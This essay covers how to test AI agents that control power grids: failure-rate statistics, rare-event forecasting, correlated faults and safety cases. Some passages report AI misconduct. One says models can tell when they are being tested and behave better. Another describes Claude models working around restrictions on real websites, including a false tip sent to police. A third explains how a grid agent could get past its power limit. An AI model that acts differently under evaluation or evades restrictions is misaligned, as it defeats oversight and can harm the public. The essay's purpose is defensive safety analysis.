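An agent that fails in a fraction p of situations has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of succeeding in n independent trials in a row. If p were 10%, the agent would have a 4.7% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. Testers who see no failures in 29 trials can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 10%.

The usual standard is 95% confidence. To find the bound, testers look for the failure rate that would leave just a 5% chance of a clean result:

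(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits this shortcut to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The exact formula is better for very small samples. After five trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

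In Xia's trials with wrong-phase records, Claude Opus 5.5 caused no violations in 23 unsafe cases. The exact upper bound on the violation rate is 12%, so an agent that approves one unsafe request in nine could have produced this result. The table extends the calculation to an agent that handles 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a year at that rate |
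|---|---|---|
| 23 | 12% | About 890 |
| 300 | 1% | 73 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | One in 137 years |

Bounding an agent's failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, an agent whose true failure rate was at that bound would have a 52% chance of failing at least once in its first year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure can cause.

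*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" here means testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures if the true failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean the agent is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how likely the agent was to be safe before anyone tested it.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. They may instead adjust the agent after a failure and restart the count, but doing this often weakens the evidence. An agent that fails 10% of the time passes a 29-trial test about once in 21 attempts. Over 20 such tests, it would have a 62% chance of passing at least one, even if the adjustments between tests left its true failure rate unchanged.

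### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this arithmetic decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. For civil aircraft, a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this is not an absurd demand. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

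However, collecting this evidence would take longer than any airline could wait. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for it to fail. The average wait would still be 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

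Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working after a period without failures. If an observer knows only that the program has run for time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. An agent that has completed 30,000 trials without failing therefore has an even chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000 tasks, which is about four years of work at 20 tasks a day.

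Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, increasing total testing nearly 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a long run without failures after the last repair before they can trust it. Retraining an AI model to remove one bad behavior raises the same concern.

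Butler and Finelli identified an exception that could help grid agents. The necessary testing time depends on how often a system acts in service and how quickly testers can run each case. They calculated that, with the same one-in-a-billion requirement and a tenth of a second per test, a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, but a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days. They set this case aside because life-critical computers of the time were fast, and each test usually takes longer on a slower system.

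An agent that works on problems lasting minutes is a slow system in this sense. If each trial takes five minutes, 100 simulators can complete 30,000 trials in 25 hours and 3 million in about 104 days. Computing time therefore doesn't prevent a bound of 1 in 10,000 and need not rule out 1 in a million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They argued that other doubts then matter more, especially whether the test equipment works properly and whether testers can tell a correct result from a wrong one. They also rejected the common belief that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, on the reliability anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

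Judging the results of a grid trial may be harder than running it. If an agent disconnects 200 MW of demand and the grid survives, testers still have to find out whether it would have survived anyway. In a simulator they can rerun the same emergency without the agent's action, which nobody can do on a real grid. Testers can compensate with 11% more trials if the software that evaluates the trials misses one failure in ten at random, but extra trials won't help if it misses every failure of one kind, as a simulator that doesn't model voltage would miss a voltage collapse.

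Testers should also record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. Such software can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They found that records that don't separate these errors can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Grid planners make the same distinction when they test for a scheme's failure to operate and its inadvertent operation. They could not assess either risk from a log that recorded four failures in 50,000 agent decisions without giving their types.

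### Adding what engineers already know

Testers usually know something about a system before trials begin. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines that earlier evidence with the trial results without assuming more than the testers know. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Many more detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the system after the trials.

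Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at or below a target ε, and let b be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. In the worst case, a good system has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above b, because clean trials then do the least to tell them apart. After n clean trials, confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

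With θ at 90%, ε at 1 in 100,000 and b at 1 in 10,000, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 clean trials instead of 30,000. With θ at 50%, the assessor needs about 32,700, so a weak initial belief doesn't reduce the number of trials. The comparison is rough because this confidence is a probability about the system, and the confidence behind the 30,000 figure is not. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make testing self-driving cars feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

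The 90% is harder to justify for an AI agent. An agent is more complex than a relay and lacks its long service record, so engineers might point to the developer's earlier models instead. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After four successful models, the chance is 83%. This assumes that the new model is as similar to the earlier ones as they were to each other, and that all four have been shown to meet the target.

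Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining evidence helps, but they expected only a modest improvement. More practically, they suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any greater reliability had to come from other protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, even though it recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

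### Predicting failures too rare to observe

Unlike ordinary software, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so testers can often measure how likely a bad response was even when the model gave a good one. Researchers have used these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each of many prompts would make a model produce a particular harmful output. They found that the riskiest prompt's probability rises in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1-in-10⁶ chance of causing the failure and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1-in-10⁴ chance, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest in 10,000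 has about a 1-in-460 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest scores on a suitable scale, fit a line to them and extend it. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases.

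A prediction accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look for trouble, but that margin is wide for an approval. An operator who needs a rate below 1 in 10,000 would need a prediction near 1 in 100,000 to allow for it. Jones and colleagues also drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source, and they leave changes in the kind of prompt to later work.

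Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how much that choice matters. They applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and predicted how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The prediction was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the line can't account for a rare kind of input missing from the test set, because the scores on common inputs may carry little information about it. To fix this, they train the model until its worst failures fit the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared prediction error by factors of 14 to 60.

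Another approach is to make a rare failure common, measure it, and work backwards to its original rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, applied this method to models given extra training to write secure code. In one case, the model had to write a program that compares two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures. The researchers calculated how the extra training had changed the model's word probabilities, then reversed the change and exaggerated the reversal until insecure code became frequent. They used the failures in that altered model to estimate the rate in the original.

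Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 checked outputs, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. It is considerably more accurate than extending a line, but it covers only failures and prompts that testers specify in advance. Testers also need the model's full word probabilities from both before and after the extra training, which a developer has but a utility that buys access to a finished model normally does not.

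The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate can vary wildly or collapse if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original. A grid agent may fail through a long series of readings and commands, any of which could go wrong in a way nobody had described. These methods are therefore least useful for the unforeseen failures that made sampling attractive, and most useful for failures engineers can already name, such as ignoring a line's limit.

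### Emergencies are scarce in a fair sample

All the bounds so far assume that the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the risk of unseen requests by assuming that they come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

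Even a perfectly representative sample consists mostly of ordinary situations, so it gives less evidence about rare ones. If one task in 1,000 is an emergency, a sample of 30,000 tasks would contain about 30 emergencies. If the agent handled all 30,000 tasks correctly, testers could conclude that its overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only that its failure rate in emergencies is below about 10%. PacifiCorp has the same difficulty at Jim Bridger, where severe faults at high output are rare.

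Zhang and colleagues expect grid agents to commonly go wrong because they earn their autonomy in normal conditions but have to use it in rare ones. They want evidence from rare conditions rather than a total of running hours. Testers can provide this evidence by sampling emergencies separately. To show that the failure rate in emergencies is below 1%, testers need 300 emergency trials without a failure. An ordinary sample would have to contain 300,000 tasks to include that many emergencies.

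But somebody must then decide what counts as an emergency and where to find 300 of them. Testers can replay past disturbances, or let a computer combine equipment failures at random. This would give them a good variety of electrical conditions, as long as the simulator represents the relevant physics. They would find it harder to invent the misleading alarms, half-finished repair notes and contradictory phone calls that may accompany a real emergency. Sampling reduces the need for a list of conditions but doesn't remove it. Testers who sampled only generation shortages would have learned nothing about the overvoltages in Spain.

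Emergencies that closely resemble familiar ones deserve special attention in trials. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed thousands of wrong answers that 18 recent models gave to simple questions. In about 8% of those answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that had changed. An agent with the same tendency might apply the standard remedy for an overload when an unusual outage had made that remedy dangerous.

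### Repeated trials and shared faults

In the formula 3/n, n is the number of independent trials. Testers who run 1,000 situations 30 times each might report 30,000 clean trials, but that number is the right n only if the agent's failures depend purely on chance. If the agent always fails in certain situations and never in others, the repeats add nothing, and the bound is 3/1,000.

Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that both patterns are common. Their test has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and they ran each question six times on every model. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers to each of the four variants in a group, or 16 in all, the average fell to 85.8%.

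| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last of these models are 6.6 percentage points apart on single tries but 29.4 points apart in consistency. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were mostly on questions it got wrong every time. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so repeating a question revealed very little that the first try had not.

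These figures probably overstate how inconsistent a grid agent would be. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and gave the models no tools. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and an agent that works mainly with text and measurements would avoid many of those errors. On groups of text questions, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83 to 97% of the time. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of a comparable set correctly when working alone with pen and paper. Still, one correct response gives a dispatcher weaker evidence than it seems that the agent will handle the same situation correctly again, particularly if the next report is worded differently.

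Repeatable faults become more serious when many organizations use the same model. Suppose 50 control rooms rely on copies of one agent during a storm, and each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a dangerous mistake. If the mistakes are independent, five or more copies will fail together less than once in 100 million such storms. If the storm instead triggers a shared fault in every copy, all 50 will fail together once in 1,000 storms. Both cases have the same average number of mistakes, and trials of a single copy would measure the same failure rate. But grid planners prepare mainly for single failures and certain combinations, not for 50 failures at once.

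Using different models gives limited protection because they can fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so every version tends to fail on them. Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI models from different companies. In one group of four variants of a spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few failures on the other three.

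Events that follow one another can also be linked. A storm may bring a series of unusual messages, and an agent that misunderstands the first may carry the mistake into its later decisions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to allow for such links. They found that an assessor needs a certain amount of confidence before testing starts. Without it, confidence that the system is reliable enough eventually falls as failure-free trials accumulate. This happens partly because a long run of successes can also come from a system whose outcomes tend to repeat, and such a system may keep failing once it starts.

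Testers can limit the problem by resetting the agent between trials, so no mistake carries over. But they would then be measuring the agent without the history it will have on duty. A whole simulated shift, with all its messages and decisions, may be a better unit for a trial. Each shift would count as one trial, so establishing a bound of 1 failure in 10,000 shifts would take 30,000 simulated shifts, or 240,000 hours of simulated time if each lasts eight hours.

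### When the AI can tell that it is being tested

A relay can't distinguish a test signal from a real fault, but a language model may notice that a situation looks artificial. The grid might have exactly 118 buses, like a standard test case, or the messages might contain none of the usual spelling mistakes. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of an Anthropic model usually considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

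A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better during the test. If so, the bound calculated from the trials applies only to its behavior under suspicion. More trials of the same kind would narrow the bound but would not extend it to behavior when the model suspects nothing. Testers can make trials harder to recognize by replaying real operating records, or they can let the agent read live data and propose actions that nobody carries out. PacifiCorp similarly watched its upgraded controllers make decisions before letting them trip anything.

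Real incidents can also show what trials have missed. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' prediction that a grid agent might relax a limit to complete its task, although the settings are very different.

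In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had already released that model, so its earlier testing had not prevented the behavior. The company described the incidents' overall impact as minimal but considered them serious enough to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The incidents alone don't give a failure rate, which would also require a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

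Some of these actions happened during evaluations, so the trials did produce the failures, but people were slow to find them. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an article in Fortune, describes a two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the message to the police. During those two months, that trial could have been wrongly counted as clean.

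## Deciding how much authority the evidence supports

Human operators don't get a list of every emergency either. When a storm causes a combination of failures that no engineer has studied, the operator on shift has to respond, and has the authority to black out a city to save the rest of the region. If people can have this authority without a study of each condition, it may seem unfair to require one for an AI agent.

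### Why people may handle emergencies nobody studied

In North America, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires companies to fill real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Transmission operators must show competence in five areas, including emergency operations and voltage control, and reliability coordinators in eight. An uncertified person may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, and the certified operator keeps ultimate responsibility.

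Employers then train operators for their own part of the grid. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires a company to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability, review the list every year, and verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task. When the company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that operators can perform it. Companies must also give operators emergency training on a simulator if they control equipment subject to the limits that keep outages from spreading.

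Grid operators have broad authority. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires transmission operators to act, or instruct others to act, to keep their area reliable. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* gives reliability coordinators a similar duty. Both duties apply whether or not anyone has studied the event.

However, operators know their most drastic action, disconnecting customers, well. NERC's *Emergency Operations* (2026) requires emergency plans that allow operators to do this manually, and a reliability coordinator reviews the plans. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, from MRO, the reliability body for central North America, describes regular drills and simulator sessions that train operators to carry out such plans quickly. So operators have often practiced the response even when the cause of an emergency is new, much as load shedding relays have a planned response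 to a shortage of any cause.

These safeguards don't make people reliable in every emergency. FERC cites the official report on the 2003 blackout, which criticized the failure to declare an emergency while operators could still intervene. The report also called for better training and certification. In 2011, nobody told San Diego Gas & Electric to disconnect customers, although there was time to do so. An agent could make mistakes and still do better than a tired dispatcher with too many alarms.

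### Which reasons apply to an AI agent

Licensing works for people partly because examiners know what they can infer about someone who passes an exam. Someone who can relieve an overload in a simulator will almost certainly understand that a line "not back in service" is unavailable, so examiners don't have to test for that. They have much less experience with which abilities go together in an AI model.

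This is why a company can accept an operator who has performed a task correctly once. A single success is very weak statistical evidence, because at 95% confidence it excludes only failure rates above 95%. Nearly all the assurance comes from what the company already knows about people. An AI agent could score higher on the same exam and still warrant less confidence in untested situations.

Only part of a human operator's accountability carries over to an AI agent. A certified operator can explain a decision to investigators and may lose their job over it. Stewart and colleagues warn that if an AI device causes a grid event, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable. A utility could settle this by naming a responsible person in advance. That person would have a strong reason to test the agent carefully, but the agent's behavior would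 be no easier to predict.

A control room could apply NERC's rule for uncertified staff to an agent and keep it under the direct supervision of a certified operator. But NERC wrote the rule for people, and it depends on the supervisor being able to follow what the uncertified person is doing.

Operators also usually have time to consult. They can call a neighboring control room, question a strange reading or ask the reliability coordinator for help. When a problem must be handled in less than a second, engineers use a relay or RAS instead of trusting a person's judgment. The human precedent therefore applies to decisions that take minutes, when an agent could usually ask a person for approval. It gives little support for letting an agent act alone when nobody has time to check.

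Licensing shows that authority can be justified by knowledge of the decision-maker instead of a list of conditions. That knowledge is still limited for AI agents, so how much evidence an operator needs depends heavily on how much the agent is allowed to do.

### Letting AI run the studies while a fixed scheme acts

An operator can benefit from an agent without giving it any control of the grid. The agent studies contingencies and proposes settings, engineers review them, and an ordinary RAS acts. The RAS can be tested in the usual ways, so the main new danger is that the agent's study is flawed.

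Two sets of tests from June 2026 indicate how well agents do this work. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair a computer model of a solar plant whose control settings were far too aggressive. The model initially failed all eight quality tests. In one, the simulated plant stopped delivering power for about 19 seconds after a dip in voltage. The agents could change only four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, typically on the first attempt, and Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

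Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The repaired models also passed with different values for the same setting, typically 1 for Opus, 0.5 for Sonnet and 1.2 for Haiku, so passing doesn't show which of these values, if any, the real plant uses. Unless somebody compares the model with the real plant, they can't rule out that the agent modelled a plant that behaves better than the one connected to the grid.

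In another task, the agents received ten possible short circuits and could simulate only three. They had to use records of earlier simulations to pick the three worst, then test whether *synchronous condensers*, spinning machines that support voltage, would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, never succeeded. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they had trouble operating the simulator, not because they misjudged the faults.

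This task required some judgment. Only one of the ten faults made the grid unstable, and it lasted 160 milliseconds. Picking the three longest faults, which lasted 180 to 200 milliseconds, would have missed it. But ten faults are few enough to simulate in full, as Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues did to find the right answers.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) sets a problem closer to the one planners face. Its test grid has 46 branches and therefore 1,035 possible pairs of outages. An agent could check 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 that would cause the worst overloads. The table shows average results over eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation.

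| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs checked and reported |
|---|---|
| Check pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Choose pairs at random | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 had the ranking by line loading among its tools and would have done better by working down that list. Its results varied widely from one version of the grid to another. None of the language models tried to make the outages less harmful by rearranging generation, although the tools allowed it. All of these models are older than the ones Kelly and colleagues tested, and newer agents would probably do better.

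Mylonas and colleagues use the term *false-safe* for an unsupported conclusion that a dangerous case is safe. This error is particularly serious in the study behind a RAS, because the scheme may have no response to a contingency the study missed. Reviewers can easily rerun the cases an agent reports, but to find an omission they have to search everything it left out.

Utilities can largely avoid this problem by keeping their ordinary screening program and letting the agent add cases to the program's list but not remove any. A weak agent then only wastes some computing time. Reviewers also need to repeat the work without the agent. The tool that Picault and Goubet built at RTE helps because it can export a study as an ordinary computer script.

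### Letting AI advise operators

When an agent recommends actions on the live grid, safety depends on how often the operator catches its mistakes. Suppose 2% of its recommendations are dangerous. If the operator rejects nine in ten of those, 0.2% of all recommendations lead to a dangerous action. If the operator approves out of habit and rejects only one in ten, the figure is 1.8%, barely below the 2% expected with no approval step.

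Before a utility relies on its operators to catch bad recommendations, it can plant some among good ones in a training simulator and count how many the operators reject. The test should use a realistic workload, since an operator who receives 12 recommendations in 15 minutes has 75 seconds for each.

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that engineers can't freeze an agent, see this workload as a reason to move beyond advice. Dispatchers rescheduling generation during the day may have to take in everything the agent produces and act on it within a 15-minute cycle. Zhang and colleagues would let people check selected stages instead of approving every result. That would save time, but any unchecked stage would need its own evidence.

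Relying on advice can also make operators worse at judging it. Stewart and colleagues warn that operators may lose the skills to do a task themselves or to recognize a risky decision. A high rate of catching an agent's bad recommendations in its first month is therefore poor evidence about its third year, so the utility has to repeat the test.

### Letting AI act within a studied envelope

An operator can let an agent act without approval if engineers have studied everything it can do. Suppose an agent controls batteries at four sites. A simple controller at each site, which the agent cannot reprogram, lets it move output at most 50 MW above or below the schedule. The agent can therefore change total output by at most 200 MW from the schedule.

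Engineers assume the agent will take the worst permitted action at the worst moment, as they do when they test a RAS for inadvertent operation. Three choices at each of four sites (50 MW up, 50 MW down or no change) give 81 combinations. Simulating each combination with 500 contingencies at 100 operating points takes about 4 million runs. At one second per run, 1,000 computers would finish in a little over an hour.

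The extremes are a sensible place to start. Power flows change roughly in proportion to the batteries' output, so the worst overload normally occurs at one extreme. Voltages and relays can behave less smoothly, so engineers should also test some values in between.

Suppose that 60% of any extra power from the batteries travels over a line rated at 600 MW. The line is carrying 450 MW, and the agent's worst action would add 120 MW, bringing it to 570 MW. This is safe unless a neighboring line fails and shifts another 70 MW onto the line, which would then carry 640 MW, 40 MW above its rating.

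Cutting the agent's limit from 200 to 120 MW after the failure would be too late if the agent had already moved the batteries off their schedule. Engineers could instead apply the lower limit whenever the line is this heavily loaded, which would keep the flow after a failure at 592 MW. Or they could have the site controllers return the batteries to their schedule as soon as the neighboring line opens, in effect adding a small RAS to guard against the agent. This would be quick enough because an overloaded line takes minutes to heat up.

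Timing also matters for frequency. If the grid holds enough reserve to cover the loss of 1,000 MW, a sudden change of 200 MW is harmless by itself. But if the agent cuts the batteries' output by 200 MW just after a 1,000 MW power plant fails, the shortage is 1,200 MW. The operator could hold more reserve, or program the site controllers to block any cut in output while frequency is low.

Engineers also have to simulate voltage, because even 200 MW can matter a great deal in the wrong conditions. In Spain, the transformer trip that began the cascade removed only 355 MW of generation.

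If the grid survives all these simulations, the operator has much the same kind of justification as for a RAS. Zhang and colleagues consider storage scheduling suitable for this arrangement, in which a person sets the limits and the agent alerts someone if conditions go outside them.

### How the 200 MW limit can fail

The limit applies to how far the batteries' output can be from their schedule, so the agent can produce a larger change by acting twice. If it raises output to 200 MW above schedule and then lowers it to 200 MW below, output drops by 400 MW. Swings every few seconds could also reinforce the natural oscillations between distant generators. Even a steady action can do harm, because two hours at 200 MW above schedule uses an extra 400 megawatt-hours that the region may need that evening.

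The site controllers can prevent much of this by limiting how far and how often the batteries move in any half hour, and by requiring them to keep a minimum amount of energy. PacifiCorp's scheme limits trip signals from Idaho Power in a similar way. Engineers then have to simulate whole sequences of actions. Zhang and colleagues likewise ask for evidence that an agent stays within its limits throughout a sequence, not just at the end.

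The study also assumes that other agents will not make the same mistake at the same time. If ten utilities each let a copy of the same agent control 200 MW, one misleading weather report could cause all ten copies to cut output together. The total change would be 2,000 MW, twice what the reserve covers, even though each utility's study had found its agent safe. Stewart and colleagues list synchronized responses that destabilize frequency or voltage among the main risks of AI on the grid.

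With 1,000 MW of reserve, the grid could tolerate at most five such agents, and only if no power plant failed at the same moment. Someone who can see the whole region would have to keep count of them. Zhang and colleagues propose a related register for promises of power, because two agents might rely on the same battery. If each promises the battery's 200 MW as reserve, the promises add up to 400 MW but only 200 MW is available.

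The agent may also affect the grid without using the batteries. If it can send messages, it might wrongly tell a dispatcher that a line is back in service, and the dispatcher might switch 800 MW onto that line. If it can trade, its offers might lead other companies to start or stop their plants. A limit on the batteries doesn't restrict these effects, and a grid simulator doesn't represent the people involved.

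The safest solution is to give this agent no way to send messages or make trades. If it has to communicate, the control room should treat its messages as advice and check them like any other advice. People may still react to what the batteries do, for example by assuming that the agent knows something they don't, so engineers can reduce the indirect effects but can't calculate a firm limit on them.

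### Writing the safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator has to state exactly what the evidence is meant to establish, which lets reviewers challenge the argument. For the storage agent, the main claim might be that no command it can issue will cause outages to spread on this grid as it is now. That claim depends on at least four others.

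| Claim | Evidence | Objection to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The batteries cannot move beyond their limits | Bench tests of the site controllers and attempts to bypass them | Could the agent obtain a password that lets it change the limits? |
| The grid survives every permitted sequence of movements | Simulations with a model that engineers have checked against real disturbances | Does the model still match the grid, including its voltages and relays? |
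| The agent has no other way to affect the grid | A review of its accounts, network connections and tools | Will dispatchers or traders react to what the batteries do? |
| Other agents will not add to the harm | A regional register with a cap on their total power | Do neighboring regions keep such a register? |

All four claims have to be true. If engineers are 95% sure of each and their doubts are unrelated, they can be only about 81% sure that all four are true. A reviewer should therefore look first for the weakest claim, which here is probably that the agent has no other way to affect the grid.

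When an objection remains unanswered, the operator can restrict the agent further instead of ending the project. For example, if the operator can't rule out that traders will react, it might lower the limit to 50 MW or stop using the agent when demand is high. The safety case should also state when it expires, for instance when a large power plant closes or the agent gets a new tool.

A safety case can still be wrong, because its evidence may come from a faulty model or its writers may fail to think of an objection. But it makes a missing study hard to overlook. A safety case for the San Onofre scheme would have needed evidence that the scheme could disconnect Path 44 without blacking out San Diego, and the scheme's owner had none.

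The safety case for the storage agent covers only the harm it could do. A utility that relies on the agent to relieve overloads needs a second safety case, with evidence from trials.

### Letting AI act without an envelope

Now suppose the agent is told to keep the region's power on and may use every control a human operator has. Engineers can't simulate its worst permitted action, because the worst it could do is black out the region.

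Some AI researchers hope to justify giving AI systems even broad authority by using quantitative guarantees. Their proposals, often called *guaranteed safe AI*, generally combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of acceptable outcomes, and a proof or calculated limit showing that the system's actions lead to those outcomes in the model. Rafy's check on grid commands has the same parts on a small scale.

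Dai and colleagues also argue that greater autonomy requires more structure. They would expand an agent's authority only when every part of its assurance, such as detecting trouble and recovering from it, has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and someone to take over. They would judge a decision rule by how it performs under the least favorable probabilities in a chosen range.

For example, suppose one battery plan causes 1 unit of harm on an ordinary evening and 40 on a windless one, while a more cautious plan causes 3 and 10. If 5% of evenings are windless, the first plan averages 2.95 units and the cautious plan 3.35. But if the true share could be as high as 15%, the first plan's worst average is 6.85 and the cautious plan's is 4.05, so the cautious plan is the better choice.

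This method protects against misjudging how common windless evenings are, but not against a danger that nobody included in the calculation. Overvoltage might have been such a danger for a planner in Spain who was thinking about shortages. Such a guarantee can cover a whole range of possibilities at once, but it still depends on somebody deciding in advance what could go wrong.

Critics doubt that such guarantees will ever be good enough for the most dangerous jobs. Dai and colleagues quote Cummings, who wrote in 2025 that "GenAI is simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". Cummings also opposes letting generative AI control weapons until people can model and predict its hallucinations, the false statements it produces. Stewart and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to test whether AI is safe to use on the grid in all scenarios.

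This criticism applies most strongly to open-ended authority. A guarantee for the storage agent requires a model of the grid and a short list of limits, but one for an agent in charge of the whole control room would also require a model of the people it talks to and a rule for ranking different kinds of harm. Nobody has written either in a form that a computer could check against every emergency.

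The criticism is weaker against the storage agent, because the grounds for its authority would hold even if the AI were as unreliable as Cummings fears. Proponents of guarantees can fairly cite such cases as proof that their approach works where engineers can describe the possible harm, but they haven't shown that it extends to authority whose possible harm nobody can describe.

Supporters of open-ended authority could instead argue that an agent only has to be better than people. Stewart and colleagues warn that avoiding AI is also risky because overworked operators misread complicated situations and manual analysis can be too slow. A utility could run an agent and its own operators through the same 300 simulated emergencies. If the operators failed in 30 and the agent in three, the utility would struggle to justify keeping the agent out of the control room.

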